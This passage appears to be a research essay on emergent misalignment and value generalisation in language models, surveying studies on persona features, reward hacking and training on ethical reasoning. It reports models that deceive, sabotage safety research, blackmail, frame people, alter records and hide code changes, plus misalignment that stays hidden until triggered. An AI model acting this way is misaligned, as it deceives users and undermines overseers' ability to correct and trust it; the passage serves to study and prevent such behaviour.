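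This makes some sense if value concepts have inferential roles. Slipping a security hole into someone's code deceives them, and malicious characters both deceive people and give cruel advice. Training that makes a model more likely to insert security holes could therefore make it more likely to deceive people in other ways and to give cruel advice. Insecure code written for a security course has none of these connections. Such links would also help explain why training on good conduct in health carried over to other subjects.

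Evidence from inside the models fits this account. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also found a feature in GPT-4o that they linked to a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the ordinary model misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used similar features to increase or reduce misalignment in four other models. Nadaf removed a small set of such features from a model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so this doesn't show that one can prevent the broader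 misalignment while still teaching the narrow behaviour.

Anthropic found in November 2025 that misbehaviour can spread in a similar way from reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. As with the insecure code, whether the misbehaviour spread depended on what the act counted as.

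Jose and Stastny reproduced both results in another model and then tried to teach the acceptable description in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents did teach the model a link it didn't already have, between reward hacking and a consequentialist view of ethics. In this one model, then, training on documents could enrich a concept's inferential role but couldn't remove the unwanted inferences already in it.

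### Other explanations of the spread

Some researchers doubt that a malicious character plays much of a role. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the training questions in the model's activity before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more evil the model's answers to it became, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict where misalignment would appear. On this explanation, a model changes most on whatever resembles its training data, as one would expect of any training.

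Li and colleagues also rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. They found no single direction for misalignment. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

The two explanations are less opposed than they look, because distance in a model's activity partly reflects which concepts a question brings up. An effect that spread through connected concepts would therefore also fade with distance. The effect of format is harder to explain simply in terms of values, since bad medical advice is as harmful in code as in prose. Perhaps the connections between concepts depend on format, much as the reversal curse depended on where a fact had appeared. Or perhaps something other than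 value concepts accounts for much of the effect. The choice of examples also matters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size led to only 20%.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how *good* values spread. They trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and used scenarios in which two values conflict to measure how each changed the models' adherence to 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. If a model sided with a value in 60% of the scenarios involving that value before training and in 80% afterwards, the score was 0.5, because training had closed half the gap to 100%.

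The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training a model on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for any such measure. So a value's connections inside a model are hard to guess from its definition, and some are unwelcome. For example, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

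### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a rater could choose one reply over another for several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Stating the reason would rule out concepts that the choice alone allows, so training on reasons should fix what value concepts mean better than training on behaviour.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, compares the two. In its tests, a model playing an agent in a fictional company has the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in order to reach its goal. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples:

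| What the examples showed | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | none | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a *user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The most striking result is in the last row. The model never faced a dilemma itself in these examples, yet it behaved well when it did face one. It also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers got the ethical reasoning by giving extra instructions to the model that wrote the examples, and those instructions could have improved the answers in other ways. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misaligned behaviour went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped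 the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the aim is to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which a model given one vague principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, was fairly well aligned, while more specific principles gave developers better control over the values those principles mentioned.

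Kutasov and colleagues expected that if a model learned about Claude's whole character from documents, fine-tuning it on part of that character would lead it to adopt the rest. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

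Other results are weaker. When Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents, their larger model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two rules but gave no examples of anyone following them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports on training with 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, or the same number about AIs that behave badly. The two sets of documents led to different results on multiple-choice questions close to their content but, on average, not in realistic tests where the model acted as an agent.

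These studies may disagree because OpenAI gave its models no safety training after the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from combining documents, reasoned examples and reinforcement learning. Reasons therefore seem to add a good deal to examples of behaviour but seem unable to replace them. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training rewarded it for doing so. In later case studies, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript, so progress on preventing blackmail did not establish how models behave in other situations.

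### How to test a value concept

A useful test needs cases in which the intended concept and its most likely rivals give different answers. For the medical assistant, these would be questions where the soothing reply is wrong and a later examination has shown what the patient had. To test guidance as well, developers can increase what the model gives up by acting on the concept, as Baines and colleagues did for following the charter, or change what the model believes about its grader.

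Developers also have to keep these cases out of training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on dilemmas resembling their tests, the models did better on the tests but no better on separate measures of misbehaviour. The training had therefore made the tests less informative about the models' safety.

Direct labels for concepts can help, as they did on the driving scenes, although many errors remained there. A label for *harm* is useful only if it comes from someone unlikely to share the raters' mistakes, such as a doctor who knows how the patient fared. The same raters working under the same conditions would repeat their mistakes. It also makes sense to label injury, consent and deception separately, because a single label for *harm* can be right when two errors cancel out, as with the car's switches. Separate labels would expose both errors.

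Finally, developers need to repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning, even on subjects unrelated to values. Holists would say that the concept itself may have changed, and the misalignment caused by training on insecure code gives everyone else a good reason to check. Repair can be easy once somebody notices the problem. Wang and colleagues eliminated that misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, and their toxic-persona feature sometimes revealed the problem before the model's answers did. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies may hide the problem until something in the context triggers it, so the tests should include contexts that resemble the harmful training data.

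The number of cases matters too. If a model makes the wrong choice in 1% of conflicts, a test with 50 conflicts has about a 60% chance of missing the fault. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 300 conflicts, and even then the result holds only for conflicts like the ones in the test.
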